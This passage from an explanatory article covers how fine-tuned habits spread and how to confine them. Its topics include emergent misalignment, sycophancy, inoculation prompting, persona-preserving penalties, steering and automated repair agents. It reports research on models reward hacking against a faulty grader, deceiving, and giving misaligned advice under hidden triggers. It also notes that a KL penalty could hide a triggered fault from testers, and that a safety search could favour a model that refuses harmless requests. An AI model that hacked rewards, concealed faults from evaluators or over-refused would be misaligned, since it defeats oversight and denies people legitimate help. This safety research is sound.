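where p_in is the rate in the training field, p_out the rate in another field, β the slope and α the intercept.

The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude. For one model, they also varied the number of examples and epochs, the batch size and the weight decay. For each pair of training and test fields, results from all five models fell close to one line. The line had an R² of 0.97 for models trained to give unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs.

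For medical advice and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a measured slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. As an example, we assume an intercept of −0.6 for both. If a model trained in its first three layers gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, which is a probit of 1.28, the line predicts a probit of −0.6 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.21 for home repairs, or 58% unsafe answers.

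| Unsafe medical answers | Predicted unsafe repair answers, early layers | Predicted unsafe repair answers, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 90% | 58% | 45% |
| 98% | 76% | 56% |

Training the early layers more gently might move a model along the line relating its medical and repair rates without changing the line's slope. If the medical rate fell from 98% to 50%, the repair rate would fall from 76% to 27%, and the gap between them would still be about 22 points.

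When LoRA and weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step, reduce spread, they do so mostly by reducing learning, because neither uses any information about the prompts that should stay the same. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13 for any pair of fields, even though the LoRA ranks ranged from 1 to 256.

By contrast, the choice of which layers to train changed the slope for unsafe advice. In all ten pairs of fields, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training the last three layers also gave lower slopes than training every layer, by a median of 0.28.

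A shallower slope is useful only once the model has learned the behaviour well. In the table, late-layer training gives the higher repair rate when the medical rate is 10%. Mukherjee and colleagues checked this without fitted lines by pairing early-layer and late-layer runs that had nearly equal rates in the training field. Across all pairs, the median difference in the other fields was only 2 points. Among pairs with a training-field rate of at least 50%, the late-layer runs' rate in the other fields was 28 points lower.

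The reason isn't clear. When the researchers added a vector for unsafe advice to activations at different depths, the slope showed no consistent trend, and the vector had its largest effect in the middle layers. If late layers simply had less control over broad behaviour, adding the vector there should also have produced a shallower slope.

The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which still spread almost completely to the other fields. Mukherjee and colleagues think the model treats all these fields as if it had trained on them. The format of the questions may contribute to this. In the paper's examples from both law and medicine, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, so a model could learn to agree with anyone who writes that way. Unsafe advice, by contrast, has to take a different form in medicine than in carpentry.

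Late-layer training can weaken useful generalisation too. When a model was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its scores on other kinds of text and other languages improved less steeply with late-layer training. The shop wants its apology to extend to complaints worded unlike any of the 300, so it would have to check that this still happens after a late-layer repair.

The line also needs calibrating before use. When it was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The slope between extreme sports and medicine was only 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The rates also depend on the judge. On the same answers about medicine and home repairs, one judging procedure classed 25.4% as unsafe and another only 4.3%, although each set of rates still followed a line.

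### Are general habits easier to learn?

These findings predict how far a pattern spreads, but they don't explain why training produces a broad habit when a narrow one fits the examples equally well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the broad habit is easier to learn. Models can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but Soligo and colleagues found the general solution "measurably more stable and more efficient". Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this kind of spread.

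The team's 2025 post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they got the narrow version by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers in other fields close to its original answers. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Unlike LoRA or weight decay, this penalty brings information about prompts outside the field into training.

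The two-weight model shows something similar on a small scale. Raising the output at (1, 0) took a move of length 1, but raising it without changing the output at (0.6, 0.8) took a move of length 1.25. In the shop's case, "always apologise" only requires the assistant to make "Sorry" a more likely opening, while "apologise if the parcel is late" also requires it to compare two dates first. Training may well produce the simpler habit sooner.

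OpenAI proposed a more specific version of this explanation and tested it on GPT-4o. If the model already has an internal representation of a malicious character, training can fit harmful examples by making that representation more active. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into directions, many of which people can interpret. One direction became notably more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

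Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced such answers. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, but not the misalignment from bad legal information. So the direction is a cause of misalignment, but probably not the only one.

Zhao and colleagues also published "The piggyback hypothesis of generalization" (2026), which offers another explanation of emergent misalignment. They took their activation-patching method from that paper.

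### What the model learned earlier

If training strengthens whatever character fits the examples, then the characters a model has already learned should affect what spreads. *Behavioral Couplings* tested this by training two models, of 9 and 20 billion parameters, on 1,000 documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends.

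The documents about Ducky did not by themselves produce either habit in the models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that contained only the duck-like explanations, and the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and both models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. The same fine-tuning never produced this habit in models that had not been given the documents.

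The effect depended on whether the fine-tuning matched the documents. When the 9-billion-parameter model learned to explain science like a teacher instead of a duck, it never discouraged friendships. Links could also form a chain. With added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

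The shop can't inspect the pretraining documents of most models it might use. If many of those documents describe a grovelling customer-service agent who apologises and then offers a refund, training a model on apologies could make it offer refunds too. The shop should therefore add refund offers to the habits it counts in the unrelated group.

How fine-tuning generalises can depend even on when pretraining stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that the same insecure-code fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. It also found that the way a model generalises can change suddenly during pretraining. One test gave the model sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7%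 after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

The researchers conjecture that the representations fine-tuning builds on can suddenly break or recover during pretraining. This fits the spillover theorem, since the overlap depends on gradients at the starting weights, but they did not measure the overlap. For the shop, this means a test on last year's model is a poor guide to how far patterns learned from the same 300 examples will spread in this year's model.

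### Where the explanations agree and conflict

A small or simple update can still have broad effects. The spillover theorem gives a reason for this in simple models, and the probit lines show much the same pattern in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The KL penalty in the 2025 post worked because it constrained the model's answers to other questions.

The results on prompts are harder to combine with those on subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that sycophancy could stay partly tied to a playful system prompt, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that it spread to every subject they tested. Both could be true of the same model. A distinctive system prompt might keep the shop's model from apologizing when it sorts mail, but not when it answers questions about sofa fabrics. This is a guess, because neither team varied prompts and subjects together.

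The evidence about layers is also hard to reconcile. Patching and steering had their largest effects in the middle of the model, whereas the slope for unsafe advice generally fell from the first layers to the last. These experiments measure different things, since steering changes activations while a model runs and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. But an explanation that located a broad character in particular layers would still have to account for both results.

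The claim that general habits are easier to learn does not seem to hold for every model, because fine-tuning on insecure code did not make every OLMo checkpoint more misaligned. Perhaps a broad habit is easy to learn only when the model has already learned a character that fits it, as the Ducky experiment suggests.

Evidence from the largest models is limited. The persona-distance results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the tests of the theorem used far smaller ones. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o supports the idea that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing character, but it didn't test whether distance from the default persona predicts how far a learned pattern spreads.

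Differences in measurement and training could explain why the goblins look like a counterexample. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, goblins learned under a nerdy, playful prompt mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points, while at OpenAI, creature words learned under a similar prompt spread to the rest of ChatGPT. But OpenAI described a proportional rise from a very low rate, which would barely show up as a difference in percentage points. Its models had also been through reinforcement learning and several rounds of training on their own answers. The two-stage experiments suggest that this training could bring the Nerdy prompt closer to the default persona, and OpenAI could check this by measuring the distance between them at each stage.

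## Keeping a learned pattern within its scope

Suppose the four groups of prompts show that the shop's assistant now apologises to customers whose parcels aren't late. To narrow the habit, the shop can change the training examples, their prompts, the loss, or the model's activations during training. Hosted fine-tuning services generally let users change only the examples and their prompts.

### Contrast examples

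A contrast example is a training prompt that resembles an in-scope prompt but should get the ordinary answer. The most useful ones differ from an in-scope example in only one detail, as in this invented pair.

| | In scope | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Order record | Lamp, promised 3 June; today is 5 June | Lamp, promised 5 June; today is 5 June |
| Customer's message | "Where is my lamp?" | "Where is my lamp?" |
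| Training answer | "Sorry, your lamp is two days late. It has reached the Leeds depot." | "Your lamp is due today. It has reached the Leeds depot." |

The message is the same in both examples, so the model can predict both openings only by comparing the dates. On late-parcel examples alone, a model that apologises to everybody could have the same loss as one that apologises only for late parcels. Adding the contrast example gives the model that apologises to everybody a higher loss.

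If the model can't tell two kinds of message apart, contrast examples only change how often it apologises to both. Suppose a share s of the training answers to such messages apologise, and the model apologises with probability q. Its average loss on that choice is

$$-s\log q - (1-s)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q equals s. So the model's apology rate on these messages will tend towards the share of apologies in the training set.

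The shop receives 50 messages a day about late parcels and 150 similar ones that need no apology. Suppose the model handles four-fifths of each group correctly but can't tell the remaining 10 late-parcel messages from the remaining 30 similar ones. If the training set has 240 apologies, and unclear messages make up the same share of the apologies as of the contrast examples, the daily errors are as follows.

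| Contrast examples | Apology rate on unclear messages | Missing apologies | Unwanted apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 2 | 24 |
| 240 | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 720 | 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The best number of contrast examples is 720 if a missing apology is as bad as an unwanted one, and 60 if it is five times as bad. Either way, putting the order record in every prompt would help more, because it leaves fewer messages unclear.

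The contrast examples also have to show the limit the model is meant to learn. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight general questions used in the insecure-code experiments. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The harmless recipes had confined the bad behaviour to topics related to fish and the sea, but not to recipes.

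Adding ordinary conversations that don't resemble the bad examples can hide a problem in a similar way. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the general questions. The rate was 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. If the shop's contrast examples are all about opening hours, the model might learn to apologise whenever anyone mentions a parcel.

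### Filtering out a tic

A developer who can recognize an unwanted habit can delete the training examples that contain it, as OpenAI did with its creature words. This doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned, so the developer has to train against it or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A filter also catches only what the developer thought to look for. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on answers that expressed popular tastes did not. A filter for harmful content would have kept both sets of answers.

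Sometimes nearly every example of the wanted behaviour also shows the bad habit. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which only 5% of the examples were free of the bad habit. Models trained for one pass on just those clean examples learned much less of the wanted behaviour. Training on them for as long as on the full dataset helped, but badly damaged the quality of the replies. If "valued customer" appears in most of the shop's training answers, the shop should delete the phrase rather than discard the answers.

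### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the training examples unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer removes the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to school math problems, written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish after the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals.

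One suggested explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose an answer opens with a Spanish word that the model normally gives a probability of 0.01. Training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the strength falls to 0.05.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the instruction was absent, possibly because the instruction mentioned malice rather than bad code. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

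Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, tested four kinds of flawed training data:

- code that passed only the visible tests,
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score,
- answers that praised users for their arithmetic,
- toxic but persuasive Reddit replies.

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, mostly with little loss of the wanted skill. On the code task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was trained entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, it still did better on the task than before training.

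Wichers and colleagues recommend testing several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, how much of this behaviour an instruction brought out predicted how well it would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen base model, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. The explanation based on surprise does not easily account for this, though an instruction could make cheating more probable without making it common enough to appear in a sample.

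Inoculation depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the original model refuses. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

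The method suits an unwanted habit that the shop's model learns along with the apology. If a larger model wrote the training replies in a grovelling style, the shop could add "Write in a grovelling style" to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. Adding an instruction to apologise in every reply would be a mistake, because the model would also apologise less for late parcels once the shop removed the instruction.

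### Traits that come back

The inoculated trait often still appears under particular prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

Another experiment used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. Putting that prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the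 persona back. But with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it had this effect, so these rates may not apply to other inoculation prompts.

Training a model on its own answers helps somewhat. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if a Qwen model had written them.

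*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring a trait back most strongly produce activations similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity between the prompts' texts did. With an open-weight model, the shop could measure activation similarity to decide which system prompts to test first.

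Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the problem by combining inoculation with contrast examples. They gave the clean 5% of their examples a variety of prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbade it, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training run. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the trait appeared less under other prompts than it did with ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted behaviour on average, and could still produce the trait on request.

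Labelling a flawed example as clean increased leakage substantially, but leaving a clean example under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so staff who aren't sure whether a reply is grovelling should leave it under that prompt. These tests used random errors, but a tired reader's errors may follow a pattern.

### A penalty for changing the default persona

Persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) adds a term to the loss that holds the model's answers under a reference prompt close to what they were. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed that behaviour spreads through a shared default persona, train on

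$$L(\theta) = L_{task}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[KL\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_{ref}, x) \,\big\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{ref}, x)\big)\Big]$$

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss under the training prompt, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, and x is a user's message. s_ref is the reference prompt, which is the default with no system message. The penalty has the same form as InstructReplay's replay loss, but here it is used to keep new behaviour from spreading to other system prompts.

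In the replay version, the original model writes answers under the default prompt, and the developer adds them to the training data. This needs no change to the loss. The table shows the percentage of replies with the learned behaviour for models trained under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and method | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, training prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
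|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain SFT | 60.1 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7 | 5.4 | 86.7 | 25.0 |

Mentions of goblins nearly disappeared under the other prompts and became slightly more common under the training prompt. PPR protects only the default prompt, yet the behaviour also became rarer under others, such as a noir detective prompt. This supports the idea of a shared persona. Reward hacking was harder to confine in Llama, which still cheated in a quarter of its replies under other prompts.

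The penalty confines bad behaviour to its trigger just as well as it confines harmless behaviour. When the arbitrary session number was the trigger for risky financial advice, the penalty raised the share of misaligned responses from 57.1% to 68.8% on prompts with the trigger and cut it from 48.8% to 3.3% on other prompts. Someone could use the same method to hide a fault from testers.

PPR separates the assistant's behavior by system prompt, but the shop also needs to separate it by subject. Protecting the default prompt doesn't teach the assistant to treat late parcels and sofa fabrics differently under the customer-service prompt. To teach that distinction, the shop has to replay the old model's answers to off-scope messages under the customer-service prompt, as contrast examples.

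### Inoculation and the penalty in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues also compared PPR with inoculation in RL. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied a test function of its own that ran without error. For RL, they reversed the direction of the divergence, with the new model as P, and weighted the penalty at 0.05. The table averages their results over four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

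| Method | Problems solved correctly | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| RL with PPR | 44.2% | 0.1% |

Inoculation removed only a quarter of the hacking and eliminated the whole gain in accuracy. One likely reason is that in RL the prompt also changes the answers the model trains on. The inoculation prompt described the loophole, so the model may have trained on answers that used it instead of answers that solved the problems.

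These results come from one small model and one loophole, and they varied widely between runs. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's RL training. That finding is about how far misbehaviour spreads from hacking, so it is compatible with inoculation failing to prevent the hacking itself.

When used with RL, PPR almost eliminated hacking even under the training prompt, whereas SFT with PPR had left the learned behaviour intact under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the penalty makes the model less likely to try the loophole, so RL has fewer cheating answers to reward.

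### Steering the activations during training

A developer with access to the weights can supply the unwanted trait during training without using a prompt. Chen and colleagues introduced this method, preventative steering, in their 2025 paper "Persona Vectors". A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when its answers show a trait and when they don't. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

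$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength, and stops adding it once training ends.

The two-weight model shows why this can work. Suppose the examples require an output of 1 where the model now gives 0. If the developer adds 0.7 during training, the weights learn to supply only the other 0.3, so the output is 0.3 once the addition stops. If the developer adds 1.3, the weights learn to supply −0.3, so too strong a vector could push the model away from the trait.

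Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with training data that encouraged malice, sycophancy or made-up facts. The method limited the growth of these traits and reduced general ability less than subtracting the vector after training did. But they measured general ability with MMLU, the multiple-choice test that did not detect severe losses in written answers in the experiments described earlier.

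*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the vector with a small set of added weights. The developer trains these weights to produce the unwanted trait, freezes them while training a second set on the flawed examples, and then removes the first set. This can help when no instruction brings out the trait.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach and removes a concept from the activations during training. If u is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the concept, the model continues with

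$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The new activations have no component along u, so training can't lower the loss by making the model rely on that direction. After training, the developer stops removing the component. Casademunt and colleagues used interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, to find candidate directions, then picked those that represented unwanted concepts. In models trained on insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

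Success depends on finding all the relevant directions, and OpenAI's direction for a malicious character did not account for every case of misalignment. Removing a direction can also block wanted behaviour that depends on it. Removing a direction for apologetic language would be a poor choice for the shop, since the assistant needs to apologise when a parcel really is late.

### What the trainer has to know beforehand

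| Remedy | Knowledge needed before training | What the trainer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Where the scope ends, and which messages fall just outside it | Examples |
| Filtering | How the habit appears in the text | Examples |
| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait, and an instruction that brings it out | Training prompts |
| PPR | Which system prompts should keep their old behaviour | The loss, or the examples for replay |
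| Preventative steering | The unwanted trait, and a suitable layer and strength | Activations |
| Concept ablation | Which internal directions carry the unwanted concept | Activations |

Nobody at OpenAI was thinking about goblins when the Nerdy reward began to favour them, so the developers couldn't have filtered them out or written an inoculation prompt against them. Concept ablation might have helped if someone had recognised the relevant direction among the candidates. PPR would have required the developers only to decide that answers outside the Nerdy personality should stay the same. It might have limited the goblins, but nobody has published a test of it on a model that large.

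The shop knows exactly which habit it is worried about and can describe where the habit should stop. The shop should start with matched pairs like the two lamp orders, and add the old assistant's replies to messages about refunds, opening hours and sofa fabrics.

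## A complete repair: training a small model out of sycophancy

The shop and its complaints are invented, but researchers have published real repairs of about the same size. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present an automated agent from the Anthropic Fellows Program that carries out a whole fine-tune with little human help. They tested it mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant with 7 billion parameters, and one of the faults they repaired was sycophancy. Here that mostly means the assistant gives in when a user wrongly objects to its correct answer.

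### From one bad example to a dataset

A3 starts from a single bad conversation. A language model agent analyses it and proposes a hypothesis, which is a category of queries that should bring out the same fault. For example, the category might be queries in which the user rejects a correct answer about geography. Each new hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the subject or the way the user objects. Before proposing it, the agent looks at sample queries from all the earlier hypotheses and at how often the model being tested failed on them, so it can find the fault beyond the original example.

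For each hypothesis, A3 writes 20 queries that should trigger the fault and 20 benign ones that resemble them. An invented pair might look like this:

| | Failing-type query | Benign query |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's earlier answer | The Danube flows into the Black Sea. | The Danube flows into the Adriatic. |
| User's reply | "No, it's the Adriatic." | "No, it's the Black Sea." |
| Wanted response | Keep the answer | Accept the correction |

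A3 uses the benign queries as contrast examples in training, and also to test whether the model has stopped changing its answers altogether.

Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses and 2,000 to 2,400 queries. A3 used 70% of the queries for training and 20% for validation, with both sets drawn from the same hypotheses. It kept the remaining 10%, which covered five or six whole hypotheses, to test the model on unfamiliar kinds of query. The agent could choose the hypotheses that differed most from the rest for this test, which makes it stricter than a random split.

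### Thirty rounds of settings

A3 trains with ordinary SFT and LoRA. For replay, its training data also includes Qwen's answers to prompts from Dolci, a public post-training dataset.

The agent chose the LoRA settings, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the share of replay and the weight of each hypothesis. It then trained a model, looked at the results and chose again, for 30 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Its instructions labelled each query as failing-type or benign and described the response the model should give, so the judge didn't have to work out either.

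Zhang and colleagues wanted a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on capability benchmarks. Within those limits, they wanted as few false alarms as possible, meaning benign queries where the model wrongly rejects a correction.

### Judging the repair by its own rule

The table shows the results on unfamiliar kinds of query. In the second row, A3 chose 20 examples to put in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

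| Method | Failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 35% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning did far better than the examples on sycophancy. DSPy, a tool that writes and improves prompts automatically, also beat the examples on sycophancy, but it was less effective than fine-tuning. In some other settings, it did worse than the examples.

The measured rate of 5.3% is above the 5% limit, but the test was too small to show whether the true rate is too. Five or six hypotheses provide only 100 to 120 queries of the failing type, so 5.3% is about six failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

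The capability results appear to meet the rule. Qwen's score fell from 52.9% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and rose from 31.5% to 33.5% on GPQA. But each score has a margin of error of more than two points either way, so a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. Both tests are also multiple-choice, so they can miss a loss in written answers.

The false-alarm rate is low, but it covers only benign queries that resemble the failing ones (the similar group in the shop example). A developer can't tell from it whether the model has become stubborn in unrelated conversations or under another system prompt.

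### What the outside benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on a sycophancy benchmark from Sharma and colleagues (2023), which A3 had no part in writing. It was still sycophantic 42% of the time, down from 68%.

The benchmark has its own questions and scoring, so the difference between 42% and 5.3% doesn't measure exactly how much worse the repair works elsewhere, but it does show that A3's unfamiliar queries were not very unfamiliar. The same agent wrote all of them, starting from one conversation, and most had a user rejecting an earlier factual answer. Holding back whole hypotheses tests whether the repair extends to other kinds of query, but only kinds that the agent thought of. Sharma and colleagues' tests include requests for feedback on a text that the user claims to like, where the model has no earlier answer to defend.

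The model had therefore over-fitted to A3's idea of sycophancy, even though it handled new queries of that sort well. The shop could make the same mistake if the same staff wrote both the training and test complaints. It should also test the assistant on real messages that arrive after the staff finish the training set.

A fall of 26 points is still well beyond the margin of error. An existing dataset would not necessarily have done better. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on sycophancy data from Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), using the same replay strategy and A3's best settings, its failure rate on A3's tests rose and its result on an outside benchmark also got worse. A3's repair of political one-sidedness was also partial, raising Qwen's score on an outside test of neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4%.

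### The same settings on Llama

The researchers also tried to repair sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a comparison for A3, they trained it with settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. Guessing would give about 10% on ten-option questions.

A3's own search avoided this collapse by devoting 85% of the training budget to replay, versus 15% in the comparison runs on Qwen. That left little of the budget for the repair. The failure rate fell by only a little over two points, and the false-alarm rate by about six.

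Zhang and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that developers need an automated agent to choose the settings. It shows that a developer has to search again for each new model, but a person could run that search, and the four-run method described earlier might be enough. They also advise developers to mix safety examples into general post-training instead of continuing to train a finished assistant. This is sensible for a model as fragile as Llama was here, but they did not compare the two approaches experimentally.

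### Automated researchers with more freedom

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to repair ten faults in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. (This is a different Chen from the one who proposed persona vectors.) The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve on the result. They could use almost any training method, but they could not use answers from a stronger model.

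For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the repair had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

They combined three to five benchmarks per fault with a geometric mean, which a single poor result pulls down sharply. A repair that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score 20%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average.

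SFT was the main training method in 901 of the 1,601 proposals (56%), followed by preference tuning (28%) and self-distillation (14%). The winning repair for deception used plain SFT with LoRA on 2,000 to 2,600 examples and closed 82% of the gap. Some of its prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so the model had to learn to correct only the false one. More data did not generally help, and for seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between training set size and score.

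Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten faults, and the best method closed only 26% of the gap. It used self-distillation, with a teacher whose activations the agents had steered away from sycophancy. To test how much the training method mattered, the researchers repeated the search with fewer methods allowed. The table shows the percentage of the gap that the best repair closed, overall and on two of the benchmarks. In one benchmark the model gives feedback on a text, and in the other it judges the user's conduct in a personal conflict.

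| Allowed methods | Overall | Feedback | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| SFT with an added KL term | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| No restriction on method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Plain SFT made good progress on feedback and hardly any on personal conflicts. By the same measure, A3 closed 38% of the gap on its outside benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data, but they ran each restricted search only once, on one 2-billion-parameter model, and scored the results only on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. Their result is a reason to try a KL term when plain SFT stalls, but it doesn't show that SFT can't repair sycophancy.

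### Did the repairs hold up?

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also tested the repairs with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios for another. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks and lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it closed 82% of the gap but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7. A middling method from the same search did about as well, scoring 5.4.

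Optimising for a single benchmark was riskier still. One team worked only on a prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap there. On three other benchmarks, its method closed 69.4% of the gap, closed 2.0%, and widened it by 11.9%, so on the last it did worse than no training. A developer who saw only the 70.9% and 69.4% results would have thought the repair was excellent.

The claim that the repairs preserved general ability rests on a lenient test. The researchers rejected a repair only if its 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score could fall by about 11 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell in all ten accepted repairs, and for five faults, including deception, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Those five would have failed a 1% limit like A3's.

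A separate experiment repaired ten faults at once in GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and limited how many harmless requests the model could refuse. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 exceeded this limit. The best rejected version scored 48 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. Without the limit, the search would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it was less willing to help.

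### A test on an early Opus checkpoint

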